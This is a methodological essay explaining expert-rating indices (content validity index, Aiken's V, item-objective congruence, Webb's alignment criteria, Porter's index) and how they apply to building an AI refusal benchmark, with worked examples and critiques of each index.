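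Wilson and colleagues also found no record of how Schipper had calculated the table. They suspected an error because the minimum rises steadily from 0.29 for 40 experts to 0.78 for nine, drops to 0.75 for eight, then jumps to 0.99 for seven. But votes come in whole numbers, which could explain the dip. Seven of eight votes gives 0.75 and eight of nine gives 0.78, and in both cases, with one more dissenter, the agreement could plausibly be due to chance. Wilson and colleagues recalculated the minimum for every panel size from 5 to 40 and for several levels of significance, so an author who cites "Lawshe's cut-off" should say which table it comes from.

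### The content validity index and Aiken's V

Nursing researchers often use the item content validity index (I-CVI). Experts rate an item's relevance from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (highly relevant), and the index is the share who answer 3 or 4. If 8 of 10 experts do, the index is 0.8. The usual cut-offs come from a 1986 paper by Mary Lynn, who required unanimity from panels of five or fewer and an index of about 0.78 from panels of six to ten.

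Denise Polit, Cheryl Beck and Steven Owen added a correction for chance in 2007. They calculate the probability that exactly *A* of *N* experts would endorse an item if each tossed a coin, and then adjust the index:

*Pc* = [*N*! / (*A*! (*N* − *A*)!)] × 0.5^*N*

kappa = (I-CVI − *Pc*) / (1 − *Pc*)

For 8 of 10, *Pc* is 45/1,024, or 0.044, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.044)/(1 − 0.044) = 0.79. Polit, Beck and Owen call any kappa above 0.74 excellent. The correction is small for a panel of ten but much larger for a small panel. If two of three experts endorse an item, the index is 0.67 but kappa is only 0.47.

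Two indices summarize a whole set of items. One is the average of the item indices, for which the usual minimum is 0.90, and the other is the share of items that every expert rates as relevant. The two can differ widely. If nine of ten experts rate each of 20 prompts as relevant, the average is 0.90 but the share is 0. The average can also be high when some items are bad. If all ten experts rate 18 prompts as relevant but only five rate the other two as relevant, the average is still 0.95.

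Reducing the ratings to "relevant" or "not relevant" throws away information. Lewis Aiken's V, published in 1985, uses the full scale, as Alqahtani notes in *Package {contentValidity}*, the manual for a program that computes these indices. It is

V = *S* / [*N*(*c* − 1)]

where *c* is the number of points on the scale and *S* adds up how far each rating lies above the lowest point. V runs from 0, if everyone gives the lowest rating, to 1, if everyone gives the highest. Aiken judged V by how often random ratings would produce a value as high. With ten experts and four points, random ratings reach 0.73 or more about 3% of the time, which makes 0.73 the minimum at the 5% level.

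### Same item, different verdicts

The table shows four ways in which ten experts might rate one prompt.

| Ratings | I-CVI | Kappa | Aiken's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 4s and two 1s | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Eight 3s and two 2s | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Ten 3s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Five 4s and five 2s | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

A prompt that all ten experts rate 3 (quite relevant) gets a perfect I-CVI but fails on V. The prompt in the top row passes on V even though two experts think it doesn't belong in the benchmark. Lawshe's question can make the indices disagree even more. If the ten experts who gave 3s also considered the first prompt useful but not essential, its CVR would be −1, the lowest possible value.

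These differences arise because raters answer a different question for each index. Asking whether an item is essential sets a strict standard, which suits a short benchmark where every item should be necessary. In a set of 1,000 prompts, hardly any single prompt is essential, so it makes more sense to ask whether each one is relevant. Authors should choose the index before collecting ratings, because anyone who computes all of them afterwards can usually find one that gives a passing result. Publishing the raw ratings solves most of this problem.

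Small panels give imprecise estimates whichever formula is used. If ten experts are a random sample of all qualified experts and 8 of them endorse an item, the 95% confidence interval for true support runs from about 44% to 97%. Such a panel can catch an item that most experts would reject, but it can't reliably rank items that score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

### Matching items to objectives

Experts who know what an item is supposed to measure may agree that it does. The item-objective congruence index, which Richard Rovinelli and Ronald Hambleton adapted from a 1950 method for personality tests, avoids this by having experts rate each item against every objective. They give +1 if the item measures the objective, 0 if they are undecided and −1 if it doesn't.

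Laosinchai, in *Adapting the Index of Item-Objective Congruence to Items with Multiple Objectives*, shows that the original formula, a double sum over experts and objectives, reduces to

index = (mean rating on the intended objective − mean rating on all the others) / 2

The company standard in the 20-item example has three areas: direct harmful requests (A), requests hidden in a longer context (B) and harmful actions with tools (C). The author writes a prompt for B in which a character in a story needs the text of a phishing email. Eight of ten experts give it +1 for B and two give −1, so the mean is 0.6. If all ten give −1 for A and for C, the index is (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8. But if five of them think the story is so thin that the prompt is really a direct request, and give it +1 for A, the mean for A is 0 and the mean for A and C together is −0.5. The index then falls to 0.55, even though the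 ratings for B haven't changed.

Laosinchai complains that far too many test developers ask experts only about the intended objective. That practice would have hidden this problem. He also extends the index to items that legitimately measure several objectives, by finding the group of objectives that gives the highest index. If the prompt counts as a test of both A and B, its index rises from 0.55 to 0.65.

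Halsall reports that Rovinelli tried the index in 1976 with a cut-off of 0.70. In one trial, 21 science teachers rated 40 items against 11 objectives, and 13 items scored below the cut-off. In another, he tested 48 items with both the index and a matching task, in which teachers wrote down the items that belonged to each objective. Eleven items failed on the index and six failed on the matching task, which required 70% of the teachers to agree. Different teachers used the two methods on any given item, so some of the difference may be due to the teachers. Halsall also objects that every item in that study had an objective written for it, which may have encouraged teachers to look for the best fit.

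In Halsall's own study, the index, the matching task and a relevance scale agreed closely. The judges found matching easiest but thought the relevance scale allowed the best judgement. Halsall preferred the index because it seldom assigned an item to more than one topic. She had hoped to check the judges against the answers of pupils who took the tests, but answers to different items weren't correlated with one another, so the study couldn't confirm that the judges had grouped the items correctly.

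Stephen Sireci and colleagues used matching on the 1996 eighth-grade science test of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which samples pupils across the United States. Martone and Sireci report that ten experts assigned each item in a sample to one of three fields of science, one of three cognitive levels and one of four themes. An item's congruence was the share of experts who chose the same category as the test's developers. If eight of the ten put an earth science item under earth science, it scored 0.8. Items needed at least 0.7 to pass.

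That cut-off is lower than 0.78, but classifying an item correctly is harder than approving it. If ten people guessed among three fields, seven or more would be right only about 2% of the time, or about 0.4% of the time with four themes. The three classifications also catch different faults, since an item can belong to the right field but test only memory when its developers wanted reasoning. Reviewers of a refusal benchmark could similarly classify prompts by type of harm, severity and whether the harm emerges in one message or several.

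### Defective items in AI benchmarks

A relevant item can still be flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, with automated tests to check whether a model's solution works. OpenAI released it in 2024 after professional developers had screened the problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), at least 59.4% of these (82 problems, or about 16% of the full set) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

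OpenAI has an interest in the result because its own models lose points on those problems. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also rated the benchmark as flawed in September 2026. A more serious limitation is that an audit of failures finds only items that are unfairly hard, because a test that accepts a wrong solution produces no failure to audit. This matters more for safety benchmarks, whose worst errors are harmful answers scored as safe. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the items that models pass.

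In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of problems written by professional mathematicians. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the new version addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43.

A panel rating relevance would probably have approved most of these items, because they covered the right subjects and the faults were in the answers and the tests. To find such faults, reviewers have to solve each problem themselves and compare their solution with the official one. In mathematics and programming, a proof or a working program can settle a disagreement between the two, but most safety items have no comparable check. If a benchmark's author says that a model should refuse to explain how lock-picking works and a reviewer disagrees, they can only consult the written policy, which may not mention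 locks.

Experts do more for safety benchmarks than judge whether a prompt belongs. For example, they set the severity weights in Yu and colleagues' mental-health benchmark. Such weights need an expert panel at least as much as the prompts do, because they can change which model ranks first.

### Where expert agreement misleads

The correction for chance assumes that experts make errors independently, but experts often share training, employers and assumptions. If all eight members of a panel work on content moderation at American technology companies, they may all overlook a scam that is common in Nigeria, or all treat a phrase as harmful because their employers' filters do. Kappa would still be 0.79, although the eight votes would be closer to one opinion than to eight independent ones. Adding more people from the same background makes the result look more certain without adding knowledge.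 Recruiting from different professions and countries, and including people affected by the harm, helps more.

In a 2020 review of expert judgement in test development, Beck concludes that when experts contradict each other there is almost never a criterion for deciding between them. The indices don't supply one. An item that splits the panel gets a low score, and the author usually drops it. This is reasonable if the item is badly worded. But if five experts consider a joke about a religion harmful and five don't, the wording isn't at fault. Dropping every such item raises the average index but leaves a benchmark that covers only undisputed harms, such as bomb recipes. An author can keep the disputed items by scoring them separately.

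Experts also rate the item itself, not how models respond to it. *Issues of validity for criterion-referenced measures* (1980), on tests that compare a pupil with a defined set of skills instead of with other pupils, argues that content validity properly concerns items, not responses, and is therefore important but not sufficient. A panel may unanimously approve a prompt about nerve gas that every model declines because of a single word. The ratings can't reveal this, but testing the models on a version without that word can.

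Experts rate only the items they are given, so even perfect ratings can't show what a benchmark leaves out. In the 20-item example, a sensible panel would give every item an I-CVI of 1.00, and the average would also be 1.00, even though two of the standard's six objectives have no items. The author can ask the experts, after they finish rating, to list anything they expected to find but didn't, or give them the full standard and have them count the items under each objective.

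## Webb's four criteria for matching a test to a standard

Norman Webb, an education researcher at the University of Wisconsin, turned the counting of items under each objective into a routine that many American states have used. His *Criteria for Alignment of Expectations and Assessments in Mathematics and Science Education* (1997) proposed comparing tests with standards on five dimensions, including fairness and the implications for teaching. According to Martone and Sireci, alignment studies have applied only the content dimension, and only four of its six parts. Reviewers use these four, now known as Webb's criteria, to check whether a test has enough items in each area, whether the items are demanding enough, how many objectives they cover and how evenly they cover them.

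Webb calls each broad area of the written document a "standard", which can be confusing. Geometry would be a standard, and finding the area of a circle would be an objective within it. In the 20-item refusal benchmark, each of the company's three areas is a standard in Webb's sense: direct harmful requests (A), requests hidden in a longer context (B) and harmful actions with tools (C). Each has one single-turn objective and one multi-step objective.

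### How reviewers code a test

A panel usually has five to seven members. In 2006, the Illinois State Board of Education brought together five mathematics teachers, supervisors and content experts for three days to review its tests for grades 3 to 8. The Nebraska Department of Education's *2010 Nebraska Mathematics Alignment Report* (2010) describes a similar review in which seven reviewers worked for three days.

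The reviewers first give each objective in the written standard a depth-of-knowledge level, based on the most demanding thinking a pupil needs to achieve it, and discuss the levels until they agree. Webb wrote his four levels for schoolwork, so the refusal items in the table show only one possible way to adapt them.

| Level | What it asks of a pupil | A comparable refusal item |
|---|---|---|
| 1, recall | State a fact or carry out a familiar procedure | A blunt request that a model could decline because of one keyword |
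| 2, skill or concept | Decide how to approach a problem, for example by organising and comparing data | A single message whose harmful purpose the model has to work out |
| 3, strategic thinking | Reason, plan and use evidence | Several innocent-looking messages that add up to a harmful request |
| 4, extended thinking | Connect many ideas in complex work, usually over a long time | A long project with tools in which the harm comes from combining many steps |

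Length alone doesn't make a task deep. *Webb Alignment Criteria* puts a pupil who takes a river's temperature every day for a month and then graphs it at level 2, because the work is repetitive. A study of the river that takes several variables into account is level 4. Similarly, a conversation where the user repeats the same blunt request 20 times is still level 1. Verbs can also mislead reviewers, since "explain" may belong to several levels depending on what the pupil has to explain.

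Each reviewer then codes every test item for its depth and for the objective it measures. Webb calls each match between an item and an objective a hit, and a reviewer may match one item to up to three objectives. Reviewers also note items that match no objective, and items that are hard for the wrong reason, such as cultural bias or a need for specialised knowledge. Webb calls this kind of difficulty a source-of-challenge problem.

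Finally, the analyst calculates the results for each reviewer and averages them. In a study of a 44-item grade 7 mathematics test from the Florida Department of Education, six reviewers recorded an average of 53.33 hits because some items matched more than one objective. In data analysis and probability, they averaged 7.83 hits, with a standard deviation of 2.27, and found items for an average of 3.83 of the seven objectives. The summary table marks each area "yes", "weak" or "no" on each criterion. Data analysis and algebra both got a "no" for depth and a "yes" for the other three criteria.

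Multiple hits can make a small test look larger. If reviewers decided that four story prompts in area B also involved harmful actions with tools, area C would go from two hits to six without any new items. Webb originally allowed reviewers to spread an item's hits across areas like this, but later removed the option because it could make a test appear to support more areas than it did.

### The four thresholds

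Categorical concurrence requires an average of at least six hits in each area. Webb chose six as the smallest number that could give a reasonably reliable score for one area. He assumed that a single item has a reliability of 0.1 and that the pass mark equals the average score. The usual formula for lengthening a test then gives six items a reliability of

(6 × 0.1) / (1 + 5 × 0.1) = 0.4

With that reliability, about 63% of pupils would get the same pass or fail result on two equivalent versions of the test, compared with 50% if a coin toss decided each result. The figure rises to 77% if the pass mark is one standard deviation from the average.

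Webb notes that states don't usually report results by area, and that a state that did would want more than 63% of test takers to be classified consistently. This also applies to a benchmark author who publishes separate scores for A, B and C. Under the same assumptions, and with normally distributed scores, classifying 80% of test takers consistently would take about 38 items per area. The number could differ for AI models, because their answers may be more closely correlated than pupils' answers, but six items is a low minimum for a published subscore.

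Depth-of-knowledge consistency requires at least 50% of the items in an area to be at or above the level of the objectives they match. Webb bases this threshold on the pass mark. Suppose a test has six items on an area, three of which reach the right level, and pupils need four correct answers to pass. Nobody can pass on the three easier items alone, but a pupil can pass with only one correct answer at the right level.

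Range-of-knowledge correspondence requires at least one hit on at least 50% of a standard's objectives, on the assumption that a test should sample at least about half of the domain. All objectives count equally. The criterion is harder to meet when a standard has many objectives, because a short test can cover only a limited number of them.

Balance of representation measures how evenly the hits fall across the objectives:

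balance = 1 − (Σ |1/*O* − *I*ₖ/*H*|) / 2

*O* is the number of objectives in the area with at least one hit, *I*ₖ is the number of hits on objective *k*, and *H* is the total number of hits. The sum runs over the *O* objectives with hits. If they all have the same number of hits, each term is zero and the index is 1. If one objective has ten hits and four others have one each, the index is 0.49, which is below Webb's minimum of 0.70.

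Webb describes a criterion as "weakly" met when the result is between 40% and 50% for depth or range, or between 0.6 and 0.7 for balance.

### The refusal benchmark under Webb's criteria

Suppose reviewers apply the method to the 20-item benchmark, agree on every code and match each item to one objective. They put the single-turn objectives at level 2 and the multi-step objectives at level 3. In area A, seven of the 12 items are so blunt that a model could decline them because of a keyword, so only five reach level 2. In area B, one multi-step item reveals its purpose in its last message and reaches only level 2, so five of the six items are at the right level. Both items in area C are crude level 1 commands, such as an instruction to delete a colleague's files.

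| Criterion | Minimum | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical concurrence | 6 hits | 12, met | 6, met | 2, not met |
| Depth of knowledge | 50% of items | 5 of 12 (42%), weak | 5 of 6 (83%), met | 0 of 2, not met |
| Range of knowledge | 50% of objectives | 1 of 2, met | 2 of 2, met | 1 of 2, met |
| Balance of representation | 0.70 | 1.00, met | 0.83, met | 1.00, met |

Area B meets all four criteria. Its six hits are split four and two, so its balance is 1 − (|1/2 − 4/6| + |1/2 − 2/6|)/2 = 0.83. Area A has plenty of items but misses the minimum for depth, and a model that only reacted to keywords would pass seven of its 12 items, or 58%. Area C fails on concurrence and depth, as expected with only two easy items.

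The balance results make less sense. A and C score a perfect 1.00 despite having no multi-step items, because the formula includes only objectives with at least one hit. When only one objective has hits, the index is always 1. If the formula included both objectives in each area, A and C would score 0.50 and fail.

This flaw also means that a benchmark's balance score can fall when its coverage improves. If the author adds one multi-step item to area A, the range rises from 50% to 100%, but the balance falls from 1.00 to 0.58, which fails the criterion. An author who wanted a high balance score would do better to leave the objective empty. Readers should therefore ignore the balance index unless the range is high.

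The index also gives higher scores to an even spread, whether or not the written standard calls for one. In area B, the benchmark has four single-turn items and two multi-step ones. The company's weights call for the reverse, but both versions score 0.83. In area C, a correct version with two single-turn items and six multi-step ones would score 0.75, while two crude commands score 1.00.

The result also depends on reviewers judging each area separately. If they treated the whole benchmark as one area with six objectives, it would have 20 hits, 10 of 20 items at the right level, four of six objectives covered and a balance of 0.65. The benchmark would then meet three criteria and weakly meet the fourth, even though it has no items on multi-step harm with tools, the objective with the most weight.

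### What Webb found in four states

In 1999, Webb published a study in which six reviewers compared the mathematics tests of four states with those states' standards. The states did best on concurrence. According to Martone and Sireci, three of the four met this criterion, although in every state at least a quarter of the areas had fewer than six items. The states also did well on balance, since the items were evenly distributed among the objectives that the tests covered, but this means little given how the index works.

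The tests did worst on depth and range. Their items generally called for less demanding thinking than the objectives did, and the tests left out too many objectives. A state that checked only whether its items fell under the right headings would have missed both problems. Benchmark authors could easily make the same mistake, because blunt single-turn prompts are the easiest to write and fit under headings such as "weapons" or "fraud".

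Some reviewers wanted to count near matches, and many were unsure how to treat items that fitted more than one objective. Webb concluded that they needed more training. Reviewers were also frustrated that they could only match items to objectives, without commenting on the quality of either. Later studies have collected such comments.

Broad objectives make range easier to achieve but can make depth harder. An objective that merges several skills may demand deeper thinking, and fewer items will then reach its level. If the company merged its single-turn and multi-step objectives, all three of its areas would have full range, but fewer items might match the merged objective's depth if reviewers set it at level 3.

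### When reviewers disagree

Webb's method averages the reviewers' codes, and an average can hide disagreement about what an item measures. Suppose six reviewers all place the same four items in area B, and three of them also place another four there. Three reviewers then have eight hits and three have four, so the average is six and area B passes. But if an item counts only when at least four of the six reviewers agree on it, B has four items and fails.

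Herman, Webb and Zuniga (2003) asked 20 University of California academics and high school mathematics teachers to compare California's Golden State Exam with the university's statement of the mathematics that students need. They agreed moderately to strongly about the topic of each item. However, Herman, Webb and Zuniga (2005), in *Measurement issues in the alignment of standards and assessments*, reported that judgements varied considerably between raters, and that the exam's apparent alignment depended on which subset of raters they used. Results also varied with the type of rater and how agreement was calculated.

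*Alignment of Mathematics State-level Standards and Assessments* (Webb, Herman and Webb, 2006) examined how disagreement among reviewers affects alignment results. Reviewers disagreed substantially about which objectives the items matched. Taking this into account made the alignment look weaker than earlier analyses had suggested, and changed which areas seemed well covered. Norman Webb, who invented the method, co-wrote the paper with its first author, Noreen Webb. The team called for clearer objectives and more training.

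A panel of five or six is therefore small for this purpose, and a different panel might reach a different verdict. Benchmark authors can mitigate this by publishing each reviewer's codes and stating how many reviewers must agree before a hit counts. The Nebraska Department of Education listed each reviewer's depth rating for every item, along with intraclass correlations, which show how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between items rather than between reviewers. These correlations only measure agreement on depth, so agreement on objectives needs a separate check.

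Webb has also doubted the thresholds. In *Issues Related to Judging the Alignment of Curriculum Standards and Assessments* (2007), he describes them as pragmatic decisions, raises five unresolved issues about how much alignment is good enough, and concludes that alignment judgements are partly subjective. No statistical theory determines the right minimums, but changing them would affect the refusal benchmark's results. Lowering the minimum for depth to 40% would give area A a clean pass, while requiring hits on two-thirds of the objectives would make A and C fail on range.

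### Achieve's protocol

Achieve, the organisation whose reviewers begin by checking a test against its blueprint, deals with disagreement by having trained experts discuss items until they reach a consensus. Rothman, Slattery and colleagues (2002) describe the procedure in *Benchmarking and Alignment of Standards and Testing*. Reviewers practise first on sample items that illustrate each rating, then on a test that others have already analysed. They work in small groups with an experienced leader.

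Once a senior reviewer has corrected the blueprint, the group rates each item for content centrality (how well its subject matter fits the objective) and performance centrality (how well it calls for the kind of thinking the objective describes). An item gets 2 for a clear match, 1A if the objective is too broad for the reviewers to be sure, 1B if the item covers only part of the objective, and 0 for a mismatch. A 1A rating can therefore point to a fault in the standard rather than the test.

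Separating content from performance is useful for safety benchmarks. If a company's objective is for its model to refuse to carry out a harmful chain of actions, a multiple-choice question about whether sending phishing emails is wrong has the right content. But it would get 0 for performance, because it tests whether the model recognises a principle rather than what the model does.

Reviewers then decide whether each item's difficulty comes from an appropriate source. One eighth-grade item asked pupils to work out the pieces of fabric for a cylindrical sports bag, with an extra two centimetres around each piece for the seams. It failed because the seam allowance was harder to understand than the geometry. Finally, the group judges the items in each area as a set. It summarises in writing whether they are challenging enough and emphasise the right content, and calculates the range, which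 is the share of objectives with at least one item. A range above 0.67 is good, and one between 0.50 and 0.66 is acceptable. Unlike Webb, Achieve has no cut-offs for the other ratings.

Rothman and colleagues report that most individual items on five states' English and mathematics tests matched their objectives well and had an appropriate source of challenge. The exception was state E's English test, which had very general objectives.

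The tests looked much worse as a whole. Reviewers made 33 judgements of the level of challenge in state A's mathematics tests, one for each area at each school level. They found it appropriate in only seven and too low in 17, and the other nine had too few items to judge. In state C's reading tests, none of nine judgements was "appropriate". Range varied from 0.27 in state A's elementary English test to 1.00 in state E's middle and high school mathematics tests. The states had tended to omit or undersample their most demanding objectives.

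Webb's study and Achieve's both found that test items tend to match their objectives in subject matter but are less difficult. The two studies used different methods, so the pattern is less likely to come from either method alone. Still, the samples are small, and the tests are more than two decades old. Achieve's five states had asked for the reviews, and Rothman and colleagues could only assume that they represented the country. Rothman and colleagues predicted that teachers would concentrate on whatever the tests covered and neglect the harder objectives. Developers who train models to do well on a safety benchmark would have the same incentive.

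Achieve's approach takes many hours of skilled reviewers' time, and its written judgements are harder to compare between tests than percentages are. A consensus can also hide disagreement as easily as an average can, unless reviewers record their own ratings before the discussion.

### What United States peer review asks for

Federal law gives American states a practical reason to commission these studies. Federal peer reviews of state standards and tests began in 1999 under a 1994 law and continued under the No Child Left Behind Act, according to *Evaluating Alignment in Large Scale Standards Based Assessment Systems* (2018), a guide from the Council of Chief State School Officers. The Department of Education's guidance for these reviews draws largely on the testing profession's *Standards* but doesn't cover them in full.

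As of September 2023, states had to document that their tests matched the academic standards in content, balance and cognitive complexity, and addressed the standards' full depth and breadth. *Alignment* (Karvonen, Winter and colleagues, 2023), a presentation at a U.S. Department of Education conference, lists these requirements along with others on writing items and maintaining the test over time. According to the notes in the department's *Session 1B*, states often forget the maintenance requirement, which includes showing how they responded to the findings of an alignment study.

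None of this requires a state to use Webb's method. In a presentation that gives their own views, not official policy, Karvonen and colleagues call it a misconception that peer reviewers accept only his criteria. Still, his criteria dominate in practice. Bowzer and Dyke (2023) report that WestEd, a research organisation, has matched items to standards for more than 25 states and national organisations, many of them for peer review, and has mostly used Webb's criteria.

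Karvonen and colleagues warn that Webb's criteria can make a sound test look badly aligned. The criteria assume that a state wants equal coverage of its standards and that all items count equally, and they require six items per area regardless of test length. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that states decide what good alignment would look like for their own test before the study starts, then interpret the findings against that.

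Benchmark authors should do the same. The company in the example could check whether its items are demanding enough by adding Webb's depth ratings to its comparison of items with weights. It could then replace the balance index, which doesn't use the weights, with one that does, such as Porter's.

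## The Porter alignment index

In 2002 Andrew Porter proposed an index of how closely two documents match after reviewers have coded both into the grid of his Surveys of Enacted Curriculum (SEC). The index gives a single number for the whole test, whereas reviewers apply Webb's criteria to one area at a time.

Teachers can also fill in an SEC survey on how much they teach of each cell. According to *Refining Methods for Estimating Critical Values for an Alignment Index* (Polikoff and Fulmer, 2013), SEC is the only common tool that can measure alignment among tests, standards and teaching.

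### From items to proportions

Traynor (2014), in *Examining Alignment Indices' Validity as Measures of Test Content Representativeness*, describes how trained reviewers independently place each objective in one to six cells and each test item in one to three. They may discuss items that confuse them, but they don't have to agree.

Each item's points are then divided equally among its cells. If a reviewer places a two-point item in three cells, each cell gets two-thirds of a point. Matching an item to several cells therefore can't make a test look larger, whereas in Webb's method it can. A refusal prompt that hides a harmful request in a story and also involves tools would count as half an item in each of those two areas.

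Each objective in the standard counts as one, regardless of its importance, and is divided among its cells. The analyst turns each grid into proportions that add up to 1, then averages each grid across reviewers.

Reviewers never match an item directly to an objective, so they can code a standard once and compare it with any number of tests. But the accuracy of the match depends on the grid. For example, if a refusal grid has one cell for single-turn harm with tools, an item about deleting files will match an objective about phishing emails.

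Reviewers also have to infer how a pupil would most likely solve each item, which Porter considered a serious difficulty. This inference may be harder with language models. A reviewer might code a long conversation as a test of whether the model can follow a harmful purpose across messages, when the model reacts only to one word in the last message.

### The formula

Porter's index is

P = 1 − (Σ |*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|) / 2

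where *x*ᵢ is the proportion of the test in cell *i*, *y*ᵢ is the proportion of the standard in that cell, and the sum runs over all cells. P is 1 if the two grids are identical and 0 if they have no content in common.

The index also equals the sum of the smaller of the two proportions in each cell. The smaller of two numbers *x* and *y* is (*x* + *y* − |*x* − *y*|)/2. The *x* values and the *y* values each add up to 1, so summing this over all cells gives (1 + 1 − Σ|*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|)/2, which is P. The index is therefore the share of content that the test and the standard have in common.

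The table applies both versions to the 20-item refusal benchmark, with the company's weights as the proportions for the standard.

| Objective | Standard | Benchmark | Difference | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (direct requests), single-turn | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A, multi-step | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B (hidden requests), single-turn | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B, multi-step | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
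| C (tools), single-turn | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| C, multi-step | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The differences add up to 1.00, so P = 1 − 1.00/2 = 0.50, and the smaller values also add up to 0.50. If the company had followed the SEC rule and counted all six objectives equally, each would have a weight of 1/6 and P would be 0.53.

### How the grid changes the result

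If the company ignores the difference between single-turn and multi-step harm, only three cells remain. The standard gives areas A, B and C weights of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, and the benchmark gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The smaller weights for the three areas are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.10, so P rises to their sum, 0.70, although no item has changed.

Merging cells never lowers P, and it raises P when a surplus in one cell cancels a shortage in the other, as in area B.

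Splitting cells can lower P. On the 60-cell grid described earlier, with ten equally important types of harm for each objective, P would be at most 0.30 even if the 20 items covered as many types as possible. If each objective also had exactly the right number of items, P would reach only 0.40. An author could therefore raise P by choosing a coarser grid, so readers need to know the grid to interpret P.

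Smithson (2015), in *A Report to the North Carolina Department of Public Instruction*, shows how much the index depends on the grid. The coarse SEC grid for mathematics has 16 topics and five levels of demand, or 80 cells. The fine one has 215 subtopics and the same five levels, or 1,075 cells. For North Carolina's grade 6 reading test, Smithson used a coarse grid of six topics and five levels. The index was 0.83 for demand alone, 0.72 for topics alone and 0.62 on the full grid.

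### Same score, different gaps

Both grids add up to 1, so the total surplus in some cells equals the total shortage in others. The refusal benchmark has a surplus of 0.50 in the single-turn cells of A and B, and a shortage of 0.50 in the multi-step cells. P doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error. Too many blunt requests waste some effort and distort the overall score, but the lack of multi-step items with tools leaves a dangerous behaviour untested.

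If the author adds 20 more direct requests to the benchmark, P falls from 0.50 to 0.40, even though the benchmark keeps every original item and now measures refusals of direct requests more precisely. The extra items matter little if a developer reports a separate score for each objective, but they matter more if the developer publishes only one overall percentage, since 32 of the 40 items are now direct requests.

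P also gives equal credit for filling any gap. Replacing two blunt requests with two multi-step items raises P to 0.60 whether the new items are in area A or area C, even if the company considers harm with tools much worse. The weights limit the credit for each objective, but they don't show which gap is most urgent.

Another benchmark of 20 items has four direct requests and 16 multi-step items with tools. The smaller values are 0.20 and 0.30, so P is again 0.50. But the model that passes every single-turn item and fails the rest would score 20% on this benchmark, compared with 90% on the original.

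Porter also suggested using the correlation between the two grids, though published studies have used only P. For the original benchmark, the correlation with the company's weights is 0.04, so the benchmark's emphasis is almost unrelated to the company's. The correlation can also mislead. It is 0.87 for the benchmark with 16 tool items, because that benchmark concentrates on the objective with the most weight, even though four of the six objectives have no items.

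An analyst can learn more by dividing the shortage into objectives with no items and objectives with too few, and the surplus into content that belongs in the standard and content that doesn't. The original benchmark has a shortage of 0.50, with 0.40 from objectives with no items and 0.10 from an objective with too few. For the other benchmark, all 0.50 comes from objectives with no items. When a researcher split the mismatch in 13 published studies into four types, the results were informative for some studies but not all.

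When a paper publishes both grids, readers can do such calculations and check the index. Smithson prints the grids for the grade 6 reading test, but they don't reproduce his result. Comprehension makes up 63% of the test in the grid but 47% in his separate table of topics. The grid for the standards adds up to 0.485 instead of 1. Rescaling it to add up to 1 gives an index of about 0.58, while Smithson reports 0.62.

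### How high P would be by chance

Some overlap occurs even if a test's items are scattered over the grid at random, so a P of 0.50 does not by itself show a moderate match. A critical value is the lowest P that random scattering would reach at most, say, 5% of the time. Gavin Fulmer's *Estimating Critical Values for Strength of Alignment Among Curriculum, Assessments, and Instruction* (2011) used simulations to find such values at the 5% and 10% levels, because there were no established criteria for judging the strength of alignment.

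Polikoff and Fulmer extended the simulations to match real SEC studies more closely, accounting for grid size, the number of points in the test and the standard, the number of reviewers, how often reviewers split an item between cells, and how well reviewers agree. They concluded that these features can heavily influence inferences about relative alignment.

The table shows how large the effects are in a simplified case. It lists the average P for random tests, assuming that the standard gives every cell the same weight, each item belongs to one cell, and every cell is equally likely.

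| Cells in the grid | 20 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (refusal example) | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 30 (reading, coarse) | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 80 (mathematics, coarse) | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 1,075 (mathematics, fine) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

A Porter index of 0.50 would be excellent on the grid with the most cells and poor on the grid with the fewest. Longer tests also get higher values by chance, because their items spread more evenly across the cells.

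Critical values are higher than these averages. Under the same assumptions, a 20-item test on the 30-cell grid needs a P of about 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level, and a 50-item test on the 80-cell grid needs about 0.53. A 20-item test on the 80-cell grid can't reach significance. Its highest possible P is 0.25, when every item falls in a different cell, and even that happens by chance 7.5% of the time.

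Splitting items between cells has a large effect on P. If reviewers place each of 20 items in three random cells of the 80-cell grid, the average P rises from 0.22 to 0.53 because the points cover more of the grid, even though the test is no better. Comparing two tests is therefore risky if one panel splits items more often than the other.

The refusal benchmark does badly by this standard. Choosing each item's objective at random, with equal probability, would have given an average P of about 0.74 with the company's actual weights. The benchmark's P is only 0.50 because it consistently over-represents objectives that are easy to write items for.

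An alignment score above chance is still weak evidence of a good match. Most of the grid's 1,075 cells concern topics that a given year group doesn't study. A test for eight-year-olds that avoids topics like trigonometry will therefore score higher than a random scattering of content, even if it covers arithmetic badly. A significant result mostly confirms that test authors don't choose topics at random, as everyone already assumed.

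### Values in practice

Published values of P range from about 0.15 to 0.80. Much of that spread could come from differences in grids and procedures, so a test with a value of 0.60 in one study isn't necessarily better than a test with 0.40 in another.

Smithson, who worked with Porter on the surveys, treats 0.50 as the minimum for acceptable alignment. He admits this is a convention, chosen because it is the middle of the scale, and that research doesn't yet show what level is good enough. He compares a low value to an abnormal medical test, which calls for further investigation but doesn't prove anything is wrong. On the coarse grids, the 17 overall values in North Carolina ranged from 0.40 to 0.64, and 14 were above 0.50.

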